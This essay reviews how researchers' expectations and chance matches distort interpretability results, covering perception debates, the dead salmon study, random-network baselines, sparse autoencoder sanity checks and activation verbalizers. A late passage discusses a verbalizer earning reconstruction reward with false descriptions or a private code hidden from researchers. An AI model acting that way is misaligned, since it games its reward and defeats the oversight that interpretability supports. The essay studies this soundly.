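Firestone and Scholl praised these experiments but doubted that they showed cognitive penetration. People who know that bananas are yellow may overcorrect to remove all the yellow, or vision may have learned from long exposure that things with this shape are yellow. They proposed showing people the bluish banana beside a grey patch and an equally blue patch, and asking which patch it matches. If the banana looks grey, people should choose the grey patch. Firestone and Scholl predicted that people would choose the blue one, but had not yet run the experiment.

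In a simple video game, players judge a ball to be faster when they have a smaller paddle. Witt and colleagues said that this effect avoided all six pitfalls. Players with the small paddle also moved earlier, as they should if the ball looked faster, and the effect persisted when a second task occupied their attention. Firestone and Scholl replied that actions can follow judgements. A driver who knows that objects in a wing mirror are closer than they look will act on the corrected distance. They also complained that nobody had asked the players what they thought the experiment was about.

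Balcetis and Cole disagreed more sharply with Firestone and Scholl about how to deal with demand. Balcetis and Cole argued that a cover story merely replaces one set of expectations with another, and they preferred other safeguards, including payment for accuracy and double-blind testing. Firestone and Scholl objected that double-blinding stops an experimenter from giving away the hypothesis but does nothing if the task itself reveals it. The same limit applies to interpretability. Hiding the answer from the person who hands out the word lists doesn't help if the reader can infer it from the prompt.

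Beck and Clevenger attacked the framework itself. When people search film clips for either humans or vehicles, cells throughout the brain's visual areas, including the first visual area of the cortex, change what they respond to. Beck and Clevenger considered this much more than a change of input, and therefore good evidence that cognition penetrates perception. Gur argued the opposite from the same kind of evidence, saying that signals returning from higher brain areas are too coarse to change fine visual detail because the cells they pass through each respond to a region of the visual field about as wide as a palm at arm's length. Firestone and Scholl added that theories based on feedback in the brain don't explain why so many illusions persist even when people know they are false.

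These replies leave the general claim open. Firestone and Scholl showed that several famous effects have ordinary explanations, but for the banana and the video game they mostly offered possible explanations without testing them. The dispute is also partly about definitions. Firestone and Scholl treat attention as part of perception, so they don't count effects that work through attention as penetration, whereas Beck and Clevenger regard some of those effects as the best examples of it. A reader who finds "spider" only because the answer directed their attention will mislead a study equally under either definition.

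### Reproducing a result from knowledge

Research on mental imagery shows how people can produce convincing data from what they already know. In a 1978 experiment, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map of an island, picture it, and mentally scan from one landmark to another. Scanning took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Kosslyn took this as evidence that a mental image has spatial properties, rather like a picture.

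Pylyshyn offered another explanation, based on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge people can use without being able to state. Everyone knows that it takes longer to look across a large distance than a small one. People asked to imagine scanning a map may take this as a request to reproduce what would happen with a real map, and so wait an appropriate time before responding. They need not be aware of doing this. The response times would then reflect what people know about looking at maps rather than how the mind stores images. Pylyshyn supported this explanation by reporting that the effect of distance disappeared when the task did not suggest moving across the map, for example when people imagined a light going out at one place and coming on at another.

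Defenders of imagery replied with experiments in which they never mentioned scanning to participants. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, and then asked whether an arrow pointed to where a dot had been. People still took longer to answer when the dot had been farther from the arrow. This makes it less plausible that they were deliberately imitating scanning, although it doesn't rule out every use of tacit knowledge.

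For *Imagery Paradigms: How Vulnerable Are They to Experimenters' Expectations?* (1983), Margaret Intons-Peterson gave her experimenters different predictions about how performance with mental images would compare with performance on visible material. The participants' results tended to follow the predictions, so experimenters could evidently pass on their expectations. Pierre Jolicoeur and Kosslyn later led experimenters to expect something other than a steady rise with distance in the time taken to scan a mental image, but the rise still appeared. Expectations may therefore have changed some imagery results without explaining the main one, the link between distance and scanning time.

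The tacit-knowledge argument also applies to readers of activations, who may report their own solution to the spider question. A convincing test needs cases where the activation supports a different reading from the one common knowledge suggests. González and colleagues did something similar by using a model whose answers were usually wrong.

### Jill and Jack

In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2012), the philosopher Susanna Siegel asks what follows if beliefs shape experience. She imagines that Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes how he looks as confirmation that he is angry.

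Seeing an angry face is normally a good reason to think that someone is angry. Siegel argues that Jill's experience supports her belief less than it otherwise would, because the belief helped to produce the experience. She compares this to gossip that travels in a circle. Jill tells Jack something, Jack forgets where he heard it and later tells it to Jill, and Jill treats his report as independent confirmation, although it gives her no new information.

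Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, hold that if something seems to be the case, a person has some reason to believe it unless they also have grounds for doubt. On this view, Jill has some reason to believe Jack is angry, because he looks angry to her and she has no idea that her existing belief makes him look that way. She may have been unreasonable to form that belief, but it would be odd to ask her to disregard what she plainly seems to see.

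Jack Lyons raised a different objection, arguing that the problem is unreliability rather than circularity. A belief weakens the support an experience provides if it makes the experience less accurate, but may strengthen that support if it makes the experience more accurate. For example, someone who expects snakes on a path may become better at spotting real ones.

Lyons's view fits the calculation in the background section, where the strength of a match as evidence depends on the reader's rates of correct and false matches. If knowing the answer made every list look like "spider", the two rates would be equal and a match would provide no evidence. But a match could become stronger evidence if a specialist's knowledge made them better at telling correct matches from false ones.

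Huemer's defence helps researchers less than it helps Jill, because a researcher who knows that expectations affect readings has grounds for doubt that Jill lacks. Siegel's warning also applies to judgement, because the strength of the evidence is about the same whether the reader's belief made the list look like "spider" or led the reader to call it a match.

### What this means for readers of activations

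It is unclear whether any published work applies cognitive penetration to interpretability by name. Philosophical work on language models often concerns other problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) discusses how to divide a network into parts, what its features represent and how to detect deception from its internals, which are questions about the model rather than about what the person studying it sees. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) does discuss evaluators, but the biases it describes are errors of inference. One is assuming that a strategy unlike the human one can't show real competence. A reader with that bias might look only for "spider" and ignore signs that the model reached "8" by another route.

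Signal detection theory, which the background section used to compare an informed reader with a blinded one, makes the difference between seeing and judging more exact. It treats each list as producing some amount of evidence for "spider" in the reader's mind. The amount varies from list to list along a bell curve, and the average is higher when the concept is present. The reader says "match" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, so a negative value means that the reader says "match" readily. Both follow from the rates of correct and false matches:

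sensitivity = z(correct-match rate) − z(false-match rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(correct-match rate) + z(false-match rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 93% becomes about 1.5. The blinded reader in the invented example had 69% correct matches and 31% false ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a criterion of 0. The informed reader had 93% and 69%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and a criterion of −½ × (1.5 + 0.5) = −1.

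This table shows that the results can be identical whether the informed reader sees something different or sees the same thing and judges it more leniently.

| Reader | Average evidence, concept absent | Average evidence, concept present | Threshold | False matches | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| Informed, with a lower threshold | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 69% | 93% |
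| Informed, to whom every list looks more like "spider" | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 69% | 93% |

In the last row, the reader's threshold is unchanged, but all the evidence has shifted up by one unit. The formulas still give a criterion of −1 because they use only the reader's answers, which can't distinguish a lower threshold from stronger apparent evidence. Xie and Zhang made this point in their reply to Firestone and Scholl. In their experiment, people were more likely to call a patch "brighter" after reading positive words, but no better at telling bright patches from dark ones. Xie and Zhang thought the patches really looked brighter, and cited differences in participants' pupil responses. Firestone and Scholl thought the pupil responses produced the effect. Changes in the pupil alter the light that enters the eye, so on their account the effect need not involve belief influencing visual processing.

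Researchers could separate the explanations for word lists by varying when readers learn the answer. One group would learn it before seeing each list, another just after the list disappeared, and a third not at all. Half of the lists would come from activations that don't represent the concept. Learning the answer after the list has gone can't change how the list looked, so if the second group made more false matches than the third, the extra ones must come from memory or judgement. If the first group made no more false matches than the second, there would be no need to suppose that perception had changed.

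If learning the answer first did produce more false matches, the cause could still be attention or priming. Researchers could show the words one at a time in the centre of the screen, so that readers couldn't choose where to look, and ask them to type each one. Someone who typed "spider" for "spinner" would have misread it, though even this could be an error of recognition. Researchers could also run a version of the El Greco test, telling readers that all the lists came from the same prompt and asking them to match each list to one of several reference lists with increasing numbers of spider-related words. If knowing the answer made every list look as if it had more spider words, this would apply to the reference lists too, and the effect should cancel out. If informed readers still chose reference lists with more spider words than blinded readers did, the cause would be their judgement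 or their wish to give the expected answer.

Such experiments would probably find little direct effect on perception, because readers usually see clearly printed words and can look at them for as long as they like. An effect is more likely with blurred or ambiguous images, such as those that researchers use to illustrate features of vision models. Passages that activate a feature are in between. The words are clear, but a long passage contains many details, and an expectation can determine which ones the reader notices.

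The difference matters less for choosing a remedy than the length of the debate suggests. Withholding the answer prevents it from changing either what a reader sees in the list or the reader's threshold for declaring a match. Statistical correction also works in both cases. The two informed readers in the table have the same error rates, so a "match" from either deserves the same weight, and researchers can measure those rates without knowing what causes them.

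The cause of the bias matters when the reader has to know the answer, for example because only a specialist who knows the task can interpret the readout. A stricter rule for what counts as a match, or feedback on past mistakes, could correct a lenient judgement. Neither would necessarily change how a list looked, just as measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't make them look equal, although a reader could learn to allow for the distortion. Paying for accuracy should discourage people from giving answers they don't believe, but it can't be relied on to correct a sincere error. Warnings can't be relied on to prevent priming either, because a reader can't decide to forget that "web" goes with "spider".

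## How often does the expected reading turn up by chance?

The word "spider" can appear in a word list even when the model does not represent spiders. Blinding does not prevent this error, because a reader who does not know the expected answer would also report the word. How often chance matches occur depends mostly on how widely the researcher searches. They should be rare if the researcher names one word and a few layers in advance, but searching every layer and position for any of several related words can produce one more than half the time.

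Several common interpretability methods have produced results that looked meaningful even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of those results came from real information about the input text, so correcting for chance would not remove them.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of chance findings comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person must have been feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the software tests each voxel separately to see whether its signal differs between looking at photographs and resting.

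The researchers used a threshold of 0.001, which a voxel with no real response would pass about one time in a thousand. They tested 8,064 voxels, so about eight should have passed by chance. Sixteen passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at a much more lenient threshold.

Many neuroscientists skipped such corrections at the time. In a fuller journal article in 2010, Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported that 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had used a correction, compared with 9 of 42 posters (21%) at one session of a recent conference. Some researchers chose which comparisons to correct depending on how the results came out. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with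 changing how researchers think about corrections.

### Counting the possible matches

Someone who searches word lists for "spider" faces the same problem, because every list is another opportunity for an accidental match. Suppose a researcher scans the top ten words at 30 layers and 12 positions, and accepts any of eight related words, such as "spider", "web" and "silk". Suppose also that each of these words has a 0.0005 chance of being in a list from an unrelated activation, as it would if the ten words came at random from 20,000 equally common ones. These figures are invented. They give 30 × 12 = 360 lists and 360 × 8 = 2,880 opportunities for a match. If the opportunities are independent:

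chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2,880 ≈ 0.76

A researcher who had named one word, five layers and one position in advance would have had only five opportunities to find the expected reading, and a chance of about 0.0025 of finding it by luck. The table uses the same invented rate to show how each choice affects that chance.

| Accepted words | Layers | Positions | Opportunities | Chance of at least one false match |
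|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 360 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 30 | 12 | 2,880 | 0.76 |

Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they give the expected reading more opportunities to turn up by chance. Rejecting "spiders" would be pedantic, and a researcher who doesn't know where the concept should appear has to look in more than one place. If the researcher also tries three wordings of the prompt and keeps the best, the probability of getting the expected reading by chance rises to about 0.99.

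The chance of a false match depends on every result the researcher would have accepted, including those in lists they never opened. A researcher who finds "web" in the tenth list and stops has checked only ten lists, but would have gone on to the 360th if necessary, so stopping early does not lower that chance.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a match from each search should raise the probability that the model represents "spider". If the broad search always produces a match when the concept is present, a match multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.3, and raises a probability of 0.50 to only 0.57. If the narrow search finds the concept in just half of the cases where it is present, a match multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.0025 = 200 and raises the same probability to 0.995. A match from the narrow search is therefore much stronger evidence, even though that search misses half of the real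 cases.

### When the lists resemble one another

Real word lists are correlated. Neighbouring layers often produce similar lists, as when "spiders" ranked first at three successive layers in the Gemma example, and related words tend to appear together. This correlation does not change the average number of false matches, which is 2,880 × 0.0005 = 1.44 in the invented example, but it makes them occur in clusters.

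Suppose the 30 layers form six blocks of five, with identical lists inside each block. There are then 72 different lists and 576 independent opportunities for a false match, so the chance of at least one falls from 0.76 to 0.25. But each false match now appears at five layers in a row. This makes false matches rarer but more convincing, because a reader who sees "spider" at five successive layers may count one piece of evidence as five.

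Correlation also affects how strict a correction should be. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false match at or below 5% across 2,880 opportunities, the chance at each one must be no more than about 0.000017. This works whether or not the tests are independent. But Bennett and colleagues note that it is probably too strict for most brain scans, where neighbouring voxels have similar signals, and so leads researchers to reject real results. It would probably be too strict for neighbouring layers for the same reason.

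### Measuring the base rate

Researchers can measure the chance of a false match by running the same search on prompts that have nothing to do with spiders, with the same accepted words, layers, positions and length of list. The share of those prompts that yield at least one match is the base rate for the whole search. Researchers don't need to assume that matches in different layers are independent, because lists from unrelated prompts should have much the same correlations between layers.

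If 50 of 200 unrelated prompts produced a match, the base rate would be 25%, give or take six percentage points. If none did, the rate would probably be below 1.5%, but not necessarily zero.

The rate of chance matches depends on the words and the prompts. "Web" may well turn up in lists from any text about the internet, whereas "tarantula" should be rare almost everywhere, so the rate for one is a poor guide to the rate for the other. Longer prompts have more positions where a match can occur, so the unrelated prompts should be about as long as the original. Researchers can also search the lists from the spider prompt for words related to other concepts, such as Paris or violins, if those words are about as common as the spider words.

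If a person decides what counts as a match, the same person has to judge the unrelated lists too. Otherwise the base rate won't reflect that person's leniency, which may be considerable. In the BERT study described earlier, annotators saw patterns in about a third of the random sets of sentences.

Testing unrelated prompts can only detect accidental matches. The spider prompt contains the word "webs", which could bring "spider" into the lists even if the model doesn't identify the animal to answer "8". To rule that out, evaluators need a paired prompt that mentions webs but doesn't require the model to identify the animal.

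A researcher can still search widely, as long as they then test what they find on separate data. Bennett and colleagues describe a similar method for brain scans, in which the researcher uses a lenient threshold to pick out a region in one half of the data and then tests that region in the other half. A researcher reading activations could scan all 360 lists on some prompts, notice that intermediate concepts tend to appear at the last token around layer 23, and then check only that layer and position on new prompts.

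### Random networks that look meaningful

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods, like the brain scan of the dead salmon, can produce findings where there is nothing to find. In place of the salmon, they used a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations across each sentence. At each layer, they then extracted the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether these correlated with the positive or negative sentiment of the reviews.

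Several components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. About one in twenty unrelated components would pass that threshold by chance, so at least some of these correlations may be false positives like those in the salmon study. But a simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than expected on sentences it had not seen, which is harder to explain by the number of tests.

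Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher applies the same method to all of them and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

The December 2025 version of the paper reports sentiment probes trained on 1,000 sentences, using every layer of the real BERT and of 20 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. The difference grew in the later layers, though, and the test is coarse because a trained layer has to beat all 20 copies to reach p = 0.048, and a single exception raises p to 0.095. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can do much better than guessing even when the network has learned nothing, but it leaves open whether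 BERT learned anything about sentiment.

Other findings survived the test. When the researchers probed for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers of BERT still did significantly better than the random copies, though by a much smaller margin than over guessing. They also probed Pythia 160M, a small open model, for the latitude and longitude of places. In this test, the random copies kept the learned embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token, and only the later layers were random. A probe could explain about 12% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, but the final layers of the trained model clearly beat the random ones.

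Méloux and colleagues collect similar reports about other methods. Circuit discovery, which looks for the components responsible for a behaviour, has produced plausible results on random networks. So has causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm and tests the match by intervening. A match can therefore pass an intervention test by chance, especially when the researcher can search through many ways of matching the network to the algorithm. Chance is a less likely explanation for the exchange of "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, since it changed the answer to the particular number the researchers expected.

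The comparison with random networks has a longer history in image recognition, where saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a model's prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a model's weights with random values, either throughout or layer by layer, and found that some maps still looked plausible (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). If replacing all the weights hardly changes a map, the map cannot be explaining what the model learned.

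Later studies qualified this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the maps did change for every tested method that leaves the model's gradients unmodified. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome also depends on the data. In its tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, two of the methods passed equally well.

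### Features and labels without learning

Sparse autoencoders raise the problem of chance in a different form, because each produces thousands of features to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages would activate the feature.

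In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the two score curves overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave every token new random numbers each time it occurred, so that even the same word had no consistent representation. Scores then fell to about the level of guessing.

Some of the labels suggest more than the feature contains. One feature in a randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and Llama described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another responded to "Christian", and its label mentioned religion, although two of its three top passages were about the fairy tales of Hans Christian Andersen. A researcher looking for a religious feature could easily have accepted that label.

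The trained models did differ from the random ones in a way that the scores did not capture. In the later layers of the trained models, features tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still matched their descriptions well. The features of random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found something extra in a trained model, not that they find nothing extra. They studied one family of models, and cite earlier research in which similar scores did separate trained from random single-layer networks.

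In a later experiment, described in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language models intact but fixed some components of their autoencoders at or near random values. They trained the other components on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. These partly random autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
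|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted autoencoders were only partly random. In one version, each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. Still, the small differences make it hard to treat a good score as proof that the model uses those features.

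Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design recovered 43%, and it recovered almost all of the features when they were equally common. So an autoencoder can reconstruct an activation quite accurately from the wrong features, and a feature labelled "spiders" may not correspond to anything the model represents separately.

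### What a random network can contain

A positive result on a random network can be correct. The network usually gives the word "awful" the same starting numbers wherever it occurs, and later layers scramble those numbers but seldom erase them. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the resulting pattern goes with negative sentiment. The activations do carry information about the review, but the link to sentiment comes from the labels.

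Heap and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their autoencoders. Any one concept appears in only a small part of a text, and random layers may preserve this sparse structure or even sharpen it. If so, the autoencoder correctly describes the little that a random network does. Their simulations made both mechanisms plausible but did not establish which matters more.

The reply is sound, but it limits what the same result can prove about a trained model. A random network that receives the spider prompt has "webs" in its input, so a probe could learn to detect from its activations that the prompt concerns spiders, even though the network could not compute the answer, 8. If the same probe succeeds on a trained model, this shows that the activations distinguish spider prompts from others, but not that training produced a representation of spiders.

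Random networks are probably less useful as a comparison for word lists. A lens uses the model's own learned output step, and if that step is random too, the lists will contain arbitrary words, which almost any trained model would beat. The trained model's own lists on unrelated prompts are a more demanding comparison.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues themselves call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and stating its uncertainty and the alternatives.

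The researcher first specifies a set of questions about the model, the explanations under consideration and a way of scoring errors. Each explanation then has an average error:

error of an explanation = average, over the questions, of the difference between the model's actual answer and the answer the explanation predicts

The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. If several tie, the evidence is not enough to choose between them, and the researcher should report them all. For example, the model might answer "8" to the original prompt because it identifies the spider, or because it uses a shortcut from "webs" and "legs" to "eight". Both explanations predict "8", so the original prompt can't be used to tell them apart. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model might help, because only the first explanation clearly predicts "6".

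The researcher should also test the preferred explanation against alternatives such as random weights, shuffled labels or a random rotation of the activations. Several of these tests need at most one extra run of the model, so computing time is a poor reason to omit them. Méloux and colleagues argue against waiting for better interpretability methods, because many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies.

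Their proposal requires researchers to report which questions and candidates they chose, so that others can see, for instance, that "spider" was the only concept under consideration. It does not stop researchers from making choices that favour a particular explanation. It also exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. Much reading of word lists is exploratory, and this is a problem only when a paper presents a match found by scanning 360 lists as if the researcher had named the word, the layer and the position beforehand.

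## Do language models used as evaluators read the activations or supply the answer themselves?

A person who reports "spider" may have found it in the word list or worked it out from the question. Similarly, a verbalizer, the second language model that describes a target model's activations in sentences, may read its answer from the activations or supply the answer itself. Researchers can investigate this more easily in models than in people, because they can remove the activations, control the information each model has and repeat the test thousands of times.

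The results are discouraging for two common methods. On a standard benchmark, a language model that saw only the input text did at least as well as verbalizers that received the activations. When researchers taught the target model facts that the verbalizer had never encountered, the verbalizer got none of them right. Newer systems have recovered some information that the input text did not contain, but their output also includes made-up details. Researchers can seldom check what these systems report about the target's reasoning.

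### How an activation becomes a sentence

Patchscopes needs no special training when the target and the verbalizer are copies of the same model. A researcher runs the target on a text and copies one activation, usually from the last token. The researcher then gives the verbalizer a short prompt with a placeholder, such as "The country of origin for x", and replaces its activation at the placeholder with the copied one. The verbalizer continues the sentence as though it had read whatever the activation represents. In the standard test, the researcher tries the replacement at each layer of the verbalizer and counts the result as correct if the right answer appears in any of the resulting texts, so a 32-layer model gets 32 attempts.

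In latent interpretation tuning, researchers first train the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, using questions with known answers. They then insert one layer's activations for every token of a text, and the verbalizer gives a single answer to a question about them. Natural language autoencoders use one activation and no question. The activation replaces one token in a fixed prompt, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about it.

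Any of these verbalizers could arrive at "spider" in three ways. The activation may represent the animal. It may only preserve the words "spins webs", from which the verbalizer infers the answer. Or the verbalizer may guess from the question. Only the first would be a finding about how the target processes the prompt. Researchers call information privileged if they can get it from a model's internals but not from its input text or by prompting it. A verbalizer that conveys no privileged information uses extra compute to report what researchers could learn without reading the activations.

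### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues tested how well a model could answer without activations. They used a benchmark of six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the constellation that contains a star. The target reads a passage that mentions the subject, and the verbalizer completes a phrase such as "The official currency of x". For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the passage and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

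| Method | What the answering model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent interpretation tuning | Activations for every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary copy of the model | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The results varied by task. With Llama, latent interpretation tuning did better than the text-only model at identifying athletes' sports (84% against 76%) but worse at identifying the countries that foods come from (45% against 58%). The Patchscopes score was also unstable. When the researchers reran the Llama test one job at a time instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which was still below the text-only score.

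The verbalizers may have used the activations to get these answers, but the benchmark can't show whether they did, because a model can do as well from the text alone.

Verbalizers do not normally see the passage, but they could still use this shortcut if the activations preserve enough of the text. To measure how much survives, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. With the activations for every token, it recovered new passages almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap. With a single activation, it scored 13 at best but often kept the gist. For example, it reconstructed "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

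The researchers then gave the reconstructed passages and the benchmark questions to an ordinary copy of Llama. With passages reconstructed from all the activations, Llama answered about 64% of the questions correctly, the same as latent interpretation tuning. With passages reconstructed from a single activation, it answered about 30% correctly, somewhat below Patchscopes, which had 32 attempts at each question. Hiding the prompt from a verbalizer therefore does not make it a blinded reader, because the activations can contain most of the prompt.

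### Facts that only one model knows

A better test uses facts that the verbalizer cannot infer from the text. Li and colleagues built one called PersonaQA, which describes 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then gave it "My name is" followed by one of the names. The verbalizer received the resulting activations and had to report the person's attributes.

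There were three versions. In the first, the attributes suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The second shuffled the attributes among the people, so Mohammad Aziz came from France and liked skiing. The third was a fantasy version, with people such as Gravos Brixuna, who came from Veloria and liked a sport called Zephyrball. The table averages the Llama results over the six attributes.

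| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Latent interpretation tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible attributes | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizers did better than the text-only model in the first row, but that alone doesn't show that they read the target's knowledge. The text-only model often gave long answers that ran past the 20-token limit. When a name no longer suggested the right answer, the Patchscopes score fell by about half and the latent interpretation tuning score fell almost to zero.

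The remaining Patchscopes score was probably due to luck. In the shuffled version, it got 24% of sports and 27% of board games right, but it had 32 attempts, and the number of popular sports and board games is limited. An ordinary copy of Llama that guessed 32 times without any activations got 19% of each right.

The researchers also compared the shuffled results with the original attributes. Latent interpretation tuning reported the newly assigned country only 3% of the time, but gave the country that suited the name 94% of the time. For Mohammad Aziz, a researcher who expected "Pakistan" would have judged the verbalizer accurate, although the target had been trained to associate him with France. However, the target probably still represented the name as Pakistani, so some of these answers may reflect a real association in its activations.

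The fantasy version removes such associations, but its zeros also need careful interpretation. The target had learned the facts and correctly completed 50% to 92% of sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", depending on the attribute. But it may not retrieve a person's country until the text requires it. If the activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" do not contain "Veloria", no verbalizer could find it there.

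A linear probe has no knowledge of the world to fill gaps with, so if it can predict attributes for people it has not seen, the activations must carry some information about them. The researchers made a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, then trained probes on 160 of the people and tested them on the other 40. The probes were right between 18% and 38% of the time. Guessing among ten equally common values would score 10%, so the activations seem to contain some information, but the evidence is weak because the scores are low and there were only 40 test cases. It does not establish that the verbalizers missed facts they could have read from the activations.

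A verbalizer might also fail to name a country because that country wasn't in its training data. Li and colleagues tested this by training the verbalizer on part of the larger fantasy dataset. Patchscopes then averaged 35% and latent interpretation tuning 24%, about as good as the probe. On its own, this would suggest that a verbalizer can read the activations once it has the necessary vocabulary.

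The reverse experiment undermines that conclusion. The researchers kept the verbalizer trained on the fantasy world, but the target was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on it. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Patchscopes averaged 37% and latent interpretation tuning 27%, slightly more than when the target had been trained on the facts. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses from a short list, but none can have come from the target. A correct answer was therefore no evidence that the target had learned the fact, because it was just as likely when the target had not.

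All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions with short factual answers, although the researchers report the same trends on some other tasks. Larger verbalizers might read activations better, but they would also have more knowledge of their own to answer from. A promising test would use questions that the verbalizer and the target model answer differently, and check whether the target's activations make the verbalizer switch to the target's answer.

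### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Natural language autoencoders give the verbalizer a stronger reason to use the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pair it with a reconstructor, another copy of the target that sees only the verbalizer's description and tries to rebuild the original activation from it. The closer the result, the larger the verbalizer's reward. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a similar system that Chalnev developed independently on the open model Qwen3-8B. The Anthropic researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

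fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which a verbalizer that ignored the activation could not have done.

But a description can earn the reward without being true, as long as the reconstructor can recover the activation from its words. In principle, the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Even so, a false description can help reconstruction. One that names the wrong Korean king, for example,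 still indicates that the text is about Korean history.

Expectations also shape the verbalizer before it is trained with any reward. It initially produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt for these summaries, which in their words "deliberately leads the witness", asked Claude to read a text and imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point. The verbalizer therefore started by imitating guesses that Claude had made from the text, without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

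Informal tests by other researchers on small open models suggest that these guesses matter. When the starting summaries all contained the same irrelevant sentence, training with the reconstruction reward soon removed it. When the summaries were deliberately false, the finished system rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, even though nearly all its claims about the text were false. One likely reason is that the descriptions still tended to quote the last word correctly, which may be enough to recover much of the activation.

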